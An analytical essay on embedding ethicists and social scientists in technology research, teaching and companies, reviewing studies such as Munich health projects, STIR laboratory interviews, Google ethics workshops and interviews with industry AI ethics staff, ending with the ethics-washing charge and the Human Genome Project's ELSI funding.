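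They leave open who should decide when the ethicist and the developers disagree. The lead developer might keep the final say, much as a doctor does after consulting a hospital's ethics service, or the team might share the decision. They ask each team to agree at the outset on who decides and how to handle disputes. They rule out a supervisory role for the ethicist. Their version of embedded ethics "eschews efforts at governing technological development", because they think people will talk openly only if the ethicist isn't there to govern them.

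This is plausible, since engineers would probably be more guarded with a colleague who could halt their work. But financial auditors and safety inspectors have authority and still get access, because the law obliges firms to let them in. An ethicist with neither a legal right to information nor a veto must rely on the team's trust.

The proposal is also inconsistent about a project's aims. McLennan and colleagues say that ethicists should not assume technology is the best answer to a social need, and they want to keep ethical work apart from efforts to make a product more acceptable or easier to sell. An ethicist following this advice might conclude that a hospital needs more nurses rather than a robot. Yet they also tell ethicists to justify the theories they use in terms of the project's specific goals, which makes it hard to see how an ethicist could justify abandoning those goals.

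### Seven projects in Munich

The same research community has since tried the idea out. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven health projects since 2019 and recommends nine methods. The embedded researchers had training in ethics, social science or both. They attended team meetings, worked in the same building where they could, and talked to colleagues individually about what they had noticed. The paper recommends at least one full-time post for the whole length of a project.

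Before a project starts, the embedded researcher reviews earlier work, identifies who has a stake in the outcome, and agrees with the team on what the role will involve. During development, the researcher observes the team's work, interviews colleagues, holds interviews and focus groups with outsiders, and checks the data for bias. They report the findings in meetings and workshops while the team can still use them. At the end, everyone writes up the results and their limitations, often together.

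Some of this work produced findings that a technical team could use directly. In a project on medical imaging, researchers tested models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The gap in performance between male and female patients was wider among old people than among young ones, which put old women at a particular disadvantage. A check on sex alone would have averaged the two gaps together. In a skin-disease project, the team held workshops based on datasheets and model cards, which are short documents stating what a model is for and where it performs badly. The discussions shaped the limitations section of a joint paper, which included a model card in its appendix.

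Other findings changed the team's questions. An embedded researcher in a neurotechnology project observed how neuroscientists dealt with patients who had brain implants in clinical trials. The observations exposed gaps in thinking about how such trials end, such as who maintains an implant afterwards. Although no engineer had asked for this, the researcher concluded that trials needed exit plans and identified who should help write them.

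In a project on robots for elderly care, nursing students discussed scenarios based on machines then under development. The students had no experience with robots, but suggested uses and set-ups the engineers had not considered. At a later workshop, engineers and nurses built a care robot out of Lego bricks, explained to one another what they meant by it, and wrote a shared statement of what responsible robotics should involve. Willem and colleagues report that the statement helped to redirect the project's work.

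METHAD, a system meant to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals, has the best claim to the integrative mode, because without the ethics there would be no product. Two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor chose its moral framework together, decided which facts about a patient should count, and trained a model on clinical cases. They insisted, for instance, that it should weigh the patient's likely quality of life after treatment as well as the number of years gained. The engineers had to find a way to represent moral considerations as variables, and the ethicist had to accept only considerations that someone could enter on a screen. An agonistic team might have begun by asking whether a hospital should seek moral advice from software at all.

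Willem and colleagues describe some difficulties. Technical colleagues often hoped that the embedded researcher would act as an ethics board and judge whether their research was acceptable. People from different fields used the same words differently. Engineers wanted quick, concrete answers, while ethicists often had more abstract interests. In interviews, some colleagues took things for granted or kept quiet about matters they didn't want to discuss with someone from their own project. Commercial partners worried about trade secrets. Embedding a researcher is also too expensive for many projects, especially in poorer countries.

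Nearly all of these problems concern how people work together. Willem and colleagues describe no project that gave up its main aim because of what an embedded researcher found, and no advice that a team rejected. Perhaps neither happened, though that would be surprising across seven projects. They also chose methods that had worked well for them and judged the results themselves, without comparing their projects with similar ones that had no ethicist. A good clinical team, for example, might have noticed the need for an exit plan without an ethicist.

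Their overview of the nine methods lists what each one contributes in a column headed "Service for project goals". Most of the entries describe help for a project that is already under way, such as creating shared knowledge or feeding findings into development. The heading alone proves little, since "service" is an ordinary word, and elsewhere they distinguish general "service-like" ethics work from the in-depth analysis they consider central.

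### Questions at the laboratory bench

An embedded adviser supplies something the team lacks, whereas socio-technical integration research (STIR) starts from the idea that scientists already make social and ethical choices in their daily work but seldom notice them. A humanist or social scientist joins a laboratory, usually for about twelve weeks, and asks staff about their decisions as they make them. Erik Fisher developed the approach during a three-year study, and others have since used it in laboratories around the world.

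The conversations follow a protocol with four headings. The scientist names an opportunity, meaning an upcoming decision, and then goes through the relevant considerations, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes. Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, found that a question about whether to repeat a gel run, a routine way of separating molecules, could bring out worries over money, time and a supervisor's expectations. A question about a confidentiality agreement could lead to a discussion of how private investors influence research.

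Researchers who use STIR look for a sequence they call midstream modulation, because it takes place between the funding of research and the use of its results. First, an influence shapes a decision without anyone remarking on it. Then the scientist becomes aware of the influence, and may go on to take it into account deliberately and change what happens in the laboratory.

The questioner is not supposed to recommend anything. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, say that the protocol keeps the questioner's values out of the conversation. It can hardly do so completely, since the questioner has to decide which answers to follow up. Schuurbiers was more open about having a purpose, which was to broaden what the scientists considered.

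*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) gives an unusually detailed account of what can change. The study took place at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees, where a team was designing a micro-organism to make a substance normally produced from petroleum. DSM assigned five researchers to the study, each with a different technical job. Between October 2009 and February 2010, Flipse interviewed each one twelve times: once at the start, ten times with the protocol, and once at the end. The recordings came to about 60 hours.

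The original protocol covered each decision from a technical and a social perspective. Flipse and colleagues added an economic perspective because they thought industrial researchers could not make sense of their decisions without it.

In the opening interview, the team's lead geneticist could not name any ethical or social issue that had come up in the past year. Three months later he readily mentioned the environmental purpose of the new process and objections to genetic modification. His conduct also changed. DSM's business department had stopped him from presenting a poster at a conference, which he thought was bad for science and probably for DSM. While discussing this with Flipse, he came to understand the department's commercial reasons and decided to lobby to present the following year. By the last interview he had permission to speak at a conference, and he now argued that the market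 needed to hear how much greener DSM's process was than one using another organism.

The interviews may not have caused this result. Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader in the meantime, and the company may have changed its mind for its own reasons.

The lead fermentation researcher organised a symposium to show colleagues why it mattered to communicate the sustainability of their work. The researcher who purified the product realised that technical data would not persuade management to use a certain machine, and began collecting information on production scenarios and their environmental effects. Four of the five had at first regarded the conversations as an addition to their jobs, but by the end all five considered them part of the job.

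These modest changes in practice also suited DSM very well. The scientists learned to make better arguments to managers and to think about the company's reputation, and the added economic perspective probably encouraged both. The geneticist came away from a conversation about the social side of genetics with a better sales argument.

Flipse and colleagues had no comparison group, so the scientists might have given fuller answers in the final interview only because they had heard the questions before. Schuurbiers had included a comparison group in his earlier study of eight doctoral students in molecular biology, at Delft in the Netherlands and Tempe in Arizona. He worked closely with four of them in the laboratory for eight to twelve hours a week, and interviewed the other four only at the beginning and the end.

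Schuurbiers found two kinds of learning. In first-order learning, people get better at pursuing the values they already hold, for example by following safety rules more thoughtfully. In second-order learning, they question the values themselves, and may ask whether their research benefits society or whether a grant proposal should promise so much. He considered second-order learning particularly important for social responsibility. The comparison had only four students on each side, too few to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. Schuurbiers also thought that work in laboratories should go together with work on institutions and policy, where many of the constraints on a doctoral student originate.

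The more recent study by Yaddanapudi and colleagues shows how easily a change in attitude can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. They recruited five early-career researchers from a large German COVID-19 project and analysed four, because one left after five weeks for lack of time. One participant said at first that talking to the public would take time away from the laboratory, but in week twelve, encouraged by the public's response, promised to take part in an open day. Yaddanapudi and colleagues list this as a change in behaviour, though it was only a plan. They had firmer evidence about two others, one of whom redistributed project money within a research group, while the other began looking for ways to make a product cheaper. After twelve weeks of such conversations, participants also have a fair idea of what the interviewer would like to hear, which may influence their answers.

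None of these laboratories was building an AI system. Yaddanapudi and colleagues report that STIR has also been used in AI research, but a method that works on weekly decisions at a laboratory bench may face different conditions in a company that trains a large model in a single expensive run. STIR needs decisions that are still open, and even in medicine, staff have few of these left halfway through a clinical trial.

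### Which kinds of embedding are service

*Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) compares STIR with other ways of working alongside scientists and engineers. It distinguishes four approaches, based on whether the outsider supports a project's existing values or introduces new ones, and whether the outsider develops the members' existing skills or brings in additional expertise.

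| Approach | Values | Skills | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | New | New | Human Practices, in which anthropologists and ethicists worked with synthetic biologists | The scientists eject the outsiders |
| Augment | Existing | New | Value sensitive design, which adds the study of human values to the design of technology | Engineers leave ethics to the specialist |
| Facilitate | Existing | Existing | The Toolbox Project, whose workshops help scientists to compare their assumptions | The project co-opts the outsiders |
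| Problematize | New | Existing | STIR | The scientists resist |

Fisher and colleagues call all four "integration", but in a different sense from the integrative mode. Augmenting and facilitating are forms of service, because the outsider works within the project's framing of the problem, either adding expertise or helping the members understand one another. Reforming and problematizing are closer to the agonistic mode, because the outsider questions the project's values. A reformer does this directly, while someone who problematizes asks questions and relies on the scientists to change course themselves.

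Most of the Munich methods belong under augmenting. Willem and colleagues ran into the danger that Fisher and colleagues associate with that approach when engineers wanted the embedded researcher to judge their ethics for them. STIR was designed to problematize, but at DSM it drifted towards facilitating, since the scientists mainly learned to pursue the company's aims more skilfully. Fisher and colleagues allow for such movement, warning that their examples are simplifications and advising people who use one approach to borrow from the one diagonally opposite. An adviser who augments could, for example, sometimes ask questions instead of giving answers, so that the engineers remain responsible for their own choices.

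Fisher and colleagues' map is limited as a guide to the integrative mode because it classifies how outsiders affect a project's values and skills, but not how the project affects the outsiders' ideas. When METHAD's ethicist had to turn moral considerations into entries on a screen, ethics changed as well as engineering. On the map, this two-way exchange could fall under "augmenting", the same category as the work of an ethicist who checks a dataset and learns nothing from it.

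### Philosophy in the computing course

McLennan and colleagues doubted that teaching would ever be enough. They argued that applying ethical principles to a wide range of real cases takes intensive study, and that few developers will become experts in both ethics and their own field. Embedded teaching has the more limited aim of getting computing students into the habit of noticing ethical questions. It takes place within ordinary technical courses so that students see these questions as part of their own subject.

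Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme is the best-known example. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded it in 2017. A philosopher, often a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow, meets the computer scientist who teaches a course, and together they look for an ethical question in the course's technical material. The philosopher then teaches a class on that question, usually followed by an assignment.

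One such module, for a course on computer networks, covered fake news on Facebook and the ethics of censorship. The subject suits the course because students who know how information spreads through a network can ask what the company that runs it should do about false stories and what it owes to people whose posts it removes. The computer scientist knows which interventions are feasible, and the philosopher can explain why reducing the spread of false stories does not by itself justify an intervention.

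Several universities have tried to measure what students gain. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto compared students who had taken an ethics module in a computing course with students who had not. They reported in 2022 that the modules increased students' interest in the ethics of technology and their confidence in dealing with it. At Northeastern University, Matthew Kopec and colleagues found in 2023 that students believed they were better prepared for ethical problems at work after taking such modules.

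A comparison group makes it less likely that the gains in interest and confidence came from growing older or following the news, but the gains are still self-reported. Interest is worth having, because a student who finds the subject dull won't take more of it. Confidence is more ambiguous, because a student may feel ready for a dispute about censorship after one good class and still reason no better than before. An overconfident engineer might also be less inclined to ask for help.

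Even if the module improves students' reasoning, it may not change what they do years later, when they notice a fault in a product that a manager wants to release. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to follow graduates who took the module and comparable graduates who didn't, and record who raised objections and what happened next. A survey at the end of the course can't measure this. The STIR studies have far smaller samples, but they observed people making real decisions at work.

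### Question, concepts, judge and control

A research project's main question is usually in the grant application. An embedded researcher who helps write the application can influence that question, and Willem and colleagues count this help as part of the first stage of the work. One who arrives after the grant is awarded can only add questions, such as how a trial of brain implants should end. In a course, the computer scientist decides what the course is about, and the computer scientist and the ethicist choose an ethical topic together within those limits.

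In a research project, both the engineers and their colleagues from the social sciences or humanities can revise their concepts, as happened in METHAD, though an embedded researcher may also spend two years checking datasets without anyone's ideas changing. University courses offer less opportunity for such mutual change. Students may come to think differently about censorship, and the philosopher has to learn how a network operates, but the technical lectures can stay the same. Philosophy then fills a gap in a computing degree, as in the service mode. Preparing a module may integrate the disciplines more than teaching it does.

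Several audiences judge a research project. The Munich researchers published in technical, medical and ethics journals, so specialists from more than one field assessed their work. When the result is a product, doctors and regulators assess it too. A teaching module is judged mainly by students and the professor who gave up class time for it, and neither is well placed to notice if the philosophy has become superficial.

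In both research projects and courses, the embedded person usually has no power to change or stop anything. The lead developer can overrule the ethicist unless the team has agreed otherwise, and the professor can drop the ethics module the next year. Embedded ethics is therefore integrative in some projects and at some moments, but otherwise it is mostly service.

### Early access and its price

Being present early is still a considerable advantage. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be; by the time they know, it has often become too hard to change. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and Willem and colleagues offer embedding as a practical response. Someone present when a team chooses its variables can ask about quality of life before the database's columns are fixed.

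Working inside a project also makes advice more specific. An outside critic could have correctly warned that medical AI may discriminate, but the finding about old women came from tests on particular models. One of the DSM scientists told Flipse that a complete outsider could not have made the same contribution. A critic who publishes after the product's release may be more independent, but may also be too late to change the product.

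This access makes the embedded person dependent on the project's goals, its funds and its colleagues' goodwill. Fisher and colleagues record the worry that scholars who work so closely with scientists lose their critical distance. They cite Valve and McNally, who suggested that collaboration requires social scientists to have some loyalty to the future that the experts have in mind. Even if no one applies pressure, an ethicist may find the project's purpose too familiar to question after a year of shared meetings.

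Money can have the same effect. McLennan and colleagues admitted that they did not know who would pay embedded ethicists in industry, but hoped that companies would do so after seeing what ethics could contribute to the "bottom line". An ethicist hired for that reason is in a weak position to recommend something that loses money. The Munich projects relied largely on public funds from German ministries and institutes and the European Union, although the pharmaceutical industry's European federation also supported one of them. Public funding makes the ethicist less dependent on a company but still dependent on the project, because the post normally ends with the grant.

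Embedded ethicists depend most on goodwill where they have no formal authority. A scientist can stop answering their questions, and a manager can stop inviting them to meetings. An ethicist who has promised to protect trade secrets can't easily appeal to the public either. McLennan and colleagues acknowledged the risk, citing the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example of what can happen where power is very unequal. They accepted that regulation or certification would sometimes be necessary to prevent embedded ethics from becoming lip service.

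The case for embedding still holds despite this objection. An ethicist without a veto saw that exit plans were needed, and patients are better off if somebody writes them. But the objection does show that good access and good advice are not enough when the advice is unwelcome. A funder could pay the ethicist's salary separately from the project's budget, so that the lead developer could not cut it after a quarrel. The contract could also require developers to answer ethical advice in writing.

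McLennan and colleagues also suggested that teams report the issues they identified, the reasons for their decisions, and any remaining disagreements, as far as confidentiality allows. Such reports would let other researchers count how often developers followed advice that required extra time or money, which would be more useful than adding a tenth method to the toolbox.

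## Ethics staff and ethics workshops inside technology companies

Large technology companies also employ ethicists, under headings such as "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "trust and safety". An ethicist on a research grant usually follows one project, whereas company staff can stay for years and see many products released. But they question the products of the company that pays them, and someone else normally decides what to release. Most of the evidence about their influence comes from interviews, along with a long account of one internal programme, written largely by people who worked on it.

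### Moral imagination at Google

Between 2019 and 2025, facilitators at Google ran more than 70 ethics workshops for the company's product and research teams, with about 1,000 participants in all. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, describe the programme and analyse what went wrong in it. They define "moral imagination", an idea they trace to the philosopher John Dewey, as realising that one's view of a decision is limited and then imagining other ways to see it.

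The workshops aim to change what engineers think their job includes. Engineers who see a product's effects on society as a matter for the legal department should come to treat them as part of engineering. Teams may also ask whether they are solving the right problem, and drop an aim if they are not. This goes beyond the service mode. Lange and colleagues place the workshops mainly under "problematize" on the map by Fisher and colleagues, next to socio-technical integration research.

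A workshop begins when a member of a team asks for one. The facilitators talk to that person about the project and write a "technomoral scenario", a story set in a future where people are using the team's technology and its ethical problems have become visible. The workshop itself takes one or two days and has three phases:

- **Reflect.** Participants act out the scenario as users, regulators, affected communities or people who want to misuse the technology.
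- **Articulate.** They discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what they are responsible for and what they don't know. Facilitators offer concepts such as autonomy and justice to engineers who have an intuition but no word for it.
- **Action.** The team writes "Responsibility Objectives", which are specific investigations, design changes or reviews that it promises to carry out. These go into documents the team already uses, such as its list of goals or the product's requirements.

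A team building software to summarise doctors' letters, for example, might promise to test it on letters about rare diseases before the next release.

To find out why some workshops went badly, Lange and colleagues collected slides, scenarios, worksheets, draft objectives, and facilitators' notes and debriefs. Lange observed ten workshops and interviewed facilitators and some participants. The researchers then chose a varied set of well-documented workshops for close analysis and picked out "critical incidents", moments when people took up an ethical point, resisted it or passed the responsibility to someone else. They coded each incident, grouped the codes into types of failure, and scanned the remaining workshops for the same patterns and for exceptions. They do not report how many workshops they analysed closely or how often each failure occurred, so the study cannot show how common the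 failures are.

### Winning the engineers' trust

Lange and colleagues explain the failures through "epistemic trust", the degree to which participants find a workshop, its facilitators and its content credible, relevant and usable. They divide this trust into five dimensions and list 23 failure modes. Nineteen each involve a single dimension, and the other four arise when two dimensions conflict.

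| Dimension | What participants need to believe | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The ethics bears on their own decisions | Talk of "fairness" never reaches a technical choice |
| Inclusivity | They can disagree safely | Everyone agrees at once and nobody looks for objections |
| Agency | The questions are theirs to answer | They leave the matter to managers, lawyers or users |
| Authority | The facilitators know what they are talking about | A facilitator gets the technology wrong |
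| Alignment | Ethical reflection supports their work | They put it off because a launch is near |

Facilitators could easily lose their authority with engineers. In one workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the architecture of the team's system, and several engineers withdrew from the discussion. They rejoined after a second facilitator with more technical knowledge admitted the error and showed that the ethical point still held after the correction. Other teams that withdrew did not rejoin. Too much philosophy also put people off, so the facilitators learned to avoid words such as "deontology".

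However, facilitators who are fluent in the engineers' technical language may also accept their view of the problem, and may lose their respect by challenging it. One facilitator described the solution as "earning the right to push back". Teams that worked well together also sometimes had shallower ethical discussions, perhaps because disagreeing felt risky.

These observations are useful to anyone who runs such a workshop. But a team may enjoy two days of discussion with people it trusts and respects without changing the product it releases.

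### After the workshop

The study's best evidence of a lasting effect is that when teams wrote their Responsibility Objectives into planning documents, the objectives kept coming up in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically "left little trace".

The advice to write commitments down where the team will see them is easy to follow and probably sound. The finding is weaker as evidence of cause and effect, because the facilitators followed up unsystematically, where they could, and the keenest teams may have been the ones that both wrote objectives down and kept talking about them. Attention to an objective also doesn't show that anyone met it. In one case, a corporate restructuring changed a team's project and the objectives were shelved, but a presentation and an internal website that the team had made survived and kept people in neighbouring teams talking.

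A planning document also suits some commitments better than others. "Test the summaries on rare diseases" fits into a list of goals, but "reconsider whether hospitals should use this" does not. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that turning ethical commitments into manageable deliverables can tame them.

They found a similar difficulty with product goals. Some participants arrived expecting "ethics police", often after a disappointing ethics review or compulsory training. The facilitators therefore presented ethics as a way to achieve the team's goals well, which won cooperation. But if people accept ethics because it is good for the product, it may become harder to use ethics to question the product. An appeal to quality can persuade a team to fix a defect, but it gives them little reason to reconsider a harmful product that works as intended and sells well. The facilitators regarded this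 as a persistent tension. Lange and colleagues suggest that voluntary participation may ease it, though it also allows teams to leave when the questions become awkward.

In the strongest example Lange and colleagues give of a team facing an unwelcome question, the facilitators gave up their agenda. A product team was struggling with a major change to its technology and found the exercises a "rigid checklist", so the facilitators asked what was keeping the engineers up at night. The team had been avoiding a conflict between fairness and the need to scale up. It spent the rest of the session on this conflict and revised its objectives for the next development cycle. Lange and colleagues describe no team that cancelled a product or gave up its main aim.

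In another workshop, a senior manager took over the conversation and presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions already made. He addressed the facilitators and largely ignored his own team. When everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat. The junior engineers deferred to him and said little. The facilitators responded by collecting written answers before anyone spoke and inviting junior members by name to speak. By the afternoon, the juniors were openly challenging his account.

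The facilitators handled this well, but Lange and colleagues do not say whether anyone reopened the decisions. The manager could still have truthfully told his superiors that the team had spent a day discussing ethics with specialists, which would be legitimation whatever the facilitators intended.

The study has other limits, most of which Lange and colleagues acknowledge. Teams volunteered, so those most hostile to ethics are missing. Nobody formally measured outcomes. Most of the authors worked or had worked at Google. They had developed the method and relied heavily on the judgement of facilitators with a stake in its success. They call their failure modes "practitioner hypotheses" and have not tested whether their nine design principles prevent them. Any bias would probably favour the programme, so the study's reports of failure are more credible than its proposed remedies.

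### Measuring a problem and fixing it

Workshops are only a small part of what ethics staff do. Staff also test models, write documentation and review products before release. In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer asked how much of this work affects products. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers.

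Ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem has little effect on the product team's work, while fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. One team got a fairness metric into the company's testing platform, but nobody was required to act on it. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures joined a high-priority project three months before its launch. The scientist summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think", followed by a request to do their best.

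The same scientist described a partial success. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings in other parts of the system. Ethics staff had more leverage at companies with mandatory release reviews, where they could insist on essential changes before a launch and leave others for later.

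Ethics staff could persuade product teams by citing regulation or by arguing that a change would improve the product for its users. One interviewee said that a lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. Companies also temporarily gave ethics staff more say during a crisis, such as a public scandal or a tense election.

The force of the legal argument counts against Lange and colleagues' claim that trust is necessary for responsible innovation, because product teams may comply with a lawyer they neither like nor consider relevant. Trust may matter most where nobody has the authority to make teams comply.

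Outside these three cases, little happened. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to start work that carried no legal risk and would clearly hurt the product. Staff also struggled to defend small groups of users. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because this "little sliver of content" would not improve the product team's main metrics. Some staff stopped asking for changes they expected product teams to refuse. The paper's title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Minimum viable ethics is the part of ethics that fits into legal compliance and quality control.

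Several interviewees thought it was right for product managers to decide. They saw their own job as supplying accurate information, which is the service mode. This view is reasonable for many trade-offs, because a product manager has to consider costs and benefits that an ethicist may overlook. It is less reasonable when the manager's own targets depend on launching on time.

### Launches, numbers and reorganisations

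In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe what it is like for ethics staff to work without authority. They interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They call ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because these staff have to win support through persuasion and personal contacts. One, whom they call Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team and instead offered to help it make a better product. The facilitators at Google had used the same approach, with the same drawback.

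The interviewees met three main obstacles. Companies organised work around launches, so a concern raised late was a nuisance even when everyone agreed with it. They also rewarded what they could measure. An intern at a large platform had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and never saw evidence that strong. Finally, frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

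Raising concerns could also damage a career. Dave (a pseudonym) started the ethics work at his company, but left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem came to light near a launch, and he had no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. A sample of six acquaintances proves little, but the result suggests a weakness in this whole literature. Researchers mostly ask ethics staff about product managers and seldom ask the managers for their view of ethics staff.

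In an earlier study, *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) tried to explain why companies adopt the kinds of ethics they do. They drew on their own fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with a base in California, most of them "ethics owners", the staff formally responsible for ethics. They identified three beliefs that shaped the work: that talented engineers can judge any problem, that technology can solve it, and that the market will reward the best solution. People who hold these beliefs tend to prefer checklists and software tools to anything that questions the business. A completed checklist can give the impression that ethics "has been done".

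They also warned that ethics procedures could lead people to accept warning signs as normal. Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster found that engineers and managers gradually did so while following their risk procedures. Another danger they raised was that companies copy one another's responses to public scandals and so share the same blind spots, partly because they rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

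If an ethics team persuades its company to drop a harmful product, the public may never hear of it, and employees bound by confidentiality might not mention it to an interviewer. The interviews may therefore understate what such teams achieve. But outsiders can't verify these cancellations, so companies can't expect credit for them.

### More posts, but a low priority

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the most recent overview, reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. It is more encouraging about how companies organise ethics work than about the power of the people who do it. Early studies mostly describe individual enthusiasts who improvised and sometimes discovered bias by accident. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests,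 internal audits and oversight committees. Good model documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. In one of the few studies to return to the same people, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they reported that the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. That figure counts papers from the whole period, so it cannot show whether the problem has improved or worsened. Companies have also begun to involve outsiders more, but usually late. Users mostly help to find faults once the main features are settled, and have little say in deciding what to build.

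A formal post can still disappear quickly. Several of the people Ahlawat interviewed lost their jobs shortly before the study or after their interview, and at one company a volunteer informally took over some of the work of a senior ethics employee who had been laid off. None of these studies tracks ethics teams over time to measure how many survive, how large they become or what power they gain. Researchers have documented the growth in posts and procedures well, but not its effect on products.

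### How to measure influence

The interviews suggest that ethics staff can change what a company measures and some details of what it builds, particularly when the law or commercial interest supports them. They seldom seem able to stop or redirect a product that the company wants. How often they succeed is unknown, because the studies were not designed to measure this. Of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

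*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) compared stories of possible harm, tailored to practitioners' own AI systems, with a baseline set of stories. Practitioners thought harder about the tailored stories and only skimmed the others. Afterwards, many reported discussing ethics with colleagues, but one had only a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and another had changed nothing. The comparison shows that tailored stories hold people's attention better, but it does not show that they led to changes in any product.

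Counting the recommendations that a company accepts would be a better measure, but it could mislead. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented, but each auditor may have had one such recommendation or dozens. A high acceptance rate is no more reliable, because ethics staff may ask only for what they expect to get. For the rate to be informative, they would need to write down their concerns before negotiating, including any view that the company should not build the product.

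Ahlawat and colleagues propose a measure that is harder to manipulate. A company that has built a bias metric into its testing system could count how often an update exceeds the agreed limit and goes ahead anyway. This would show whether the metric constrains anyone, though only for harms that already have a metric.

A fuller study could use a waiting list, randomly assigning half the teams that ask for a workshop to attend now and half to attend some months later. Each team would first record what it planned to release and when. Outside reviewers, unaware of which teams had attended, would later compare the plans with what happened and estimate how much time or money each change had required and which features had been lost. They would have to include cancelled products. Randomisation would account for the possibility that keen teams improve anyway, but the study would not show how workshops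 affect teams that never volunteer.

Such a study would need many teams. Suppose 20% of teams would make a costly change without a workshop and 40% would after one. With 35 teams in each group, roughly the size of Google's whole programme, a trial would have less than a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Several companies would probably have to take part.

Compulsory reviews need a different comparison, because product teams that expect a review may remove problems beforehand. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies where an initial assessment sent "sensitive" products to a committee. Researchers could compare products just above and just below the threshold for referral, and check whether teams describe their products in ways that avoid the committee. To separate the effect of good advice from the effect of reviewers' authority, a company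 could also let reviewers delay a launch in some randomly chosen cases and only advise in the rest.

Researchers could not do any of this without access to internal plans and a contractual right to publish unfavourable results. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

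## The charge that outside experts lend legitimacy without power

A company can announce that it consulted ethicists without publishing what they recommended or whether it listened. Critics have therefore long suspected that laboratories, governments and companies bring in scholars from outside engineering to make technical decisions look respectable. As an argument, the charge runs like this:

1. The outside experts neither set the question nor have the power to stop the project.
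2. Their presence makes the decision look better justified to some audience, such as voters, customers or legislators.
3. That audience then asks for less of something stronger, such as a law or an independent audit.
4. The experts' work therefore serves the decision and does not shape it.

Outside experts can lend a firm legitimacy without anyone intending it. Suppose a firm that makes hospital software sincerely wants advice, so it hires a philosopher and lists the philosopher's name on its website. A health official with forty products to check and time for ten sees the name and moves on to another firm. The philosopher may have done good work, but the product still got less scrutiny because of the name.

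The charge is usually called "ethics washing", a term that normally implies a motive. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses it for companies that take part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent regulation, as Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines*. Much of the dispute is about such motives, but they don't reliably predict what an ethics programme will achieve. It can end up changing the law even if its founder was cynical, or only reassure people even if the founder was sincere.

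The conclusion also doesn't follow from the three premises, because an adviser with no veto can still persuade. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the advisers did not persuade the people with power to change the decision. Critics seldom state this premise, and they would have to establish it separately for each decision.

### Five per cent for ethics

The longest test of the charge comes from genetics. The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced the human genome between 1990 and 2003, was the first federally funded science project in the United States to spend part of its budget studying its own effects on society. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the first head of the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the plan at a press conference in 1988. Eugenics had led to compulsory sterilisation in America and inspired mass murder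 in Germany, and people feared that insurers and employers would misuse genetic tests. The project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) became the model for others elsewhere.

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces how ELSI research was funded. The genome centre at the NIH first gave it 3% of its budget and raised this to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other sponsor, gave 3% after Senator Al Gore pressed it to make a comparable commitment. In 1993 Congress required the NIH centre to spend at least 5%. The NIH programme's budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020. By 2014 it had funded more than 480 projects at a cost of nearly $317 million, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (2014).

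While geneticists sequenced the genome, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists studied what people might do with the results, working on privacy, insurance, genetic counselling and the introduction of tests into medicine. Critics said that this placed them "downstream" of the science, where they could study how a test would affect a patient but not whether the project was worth the billions spent on it.

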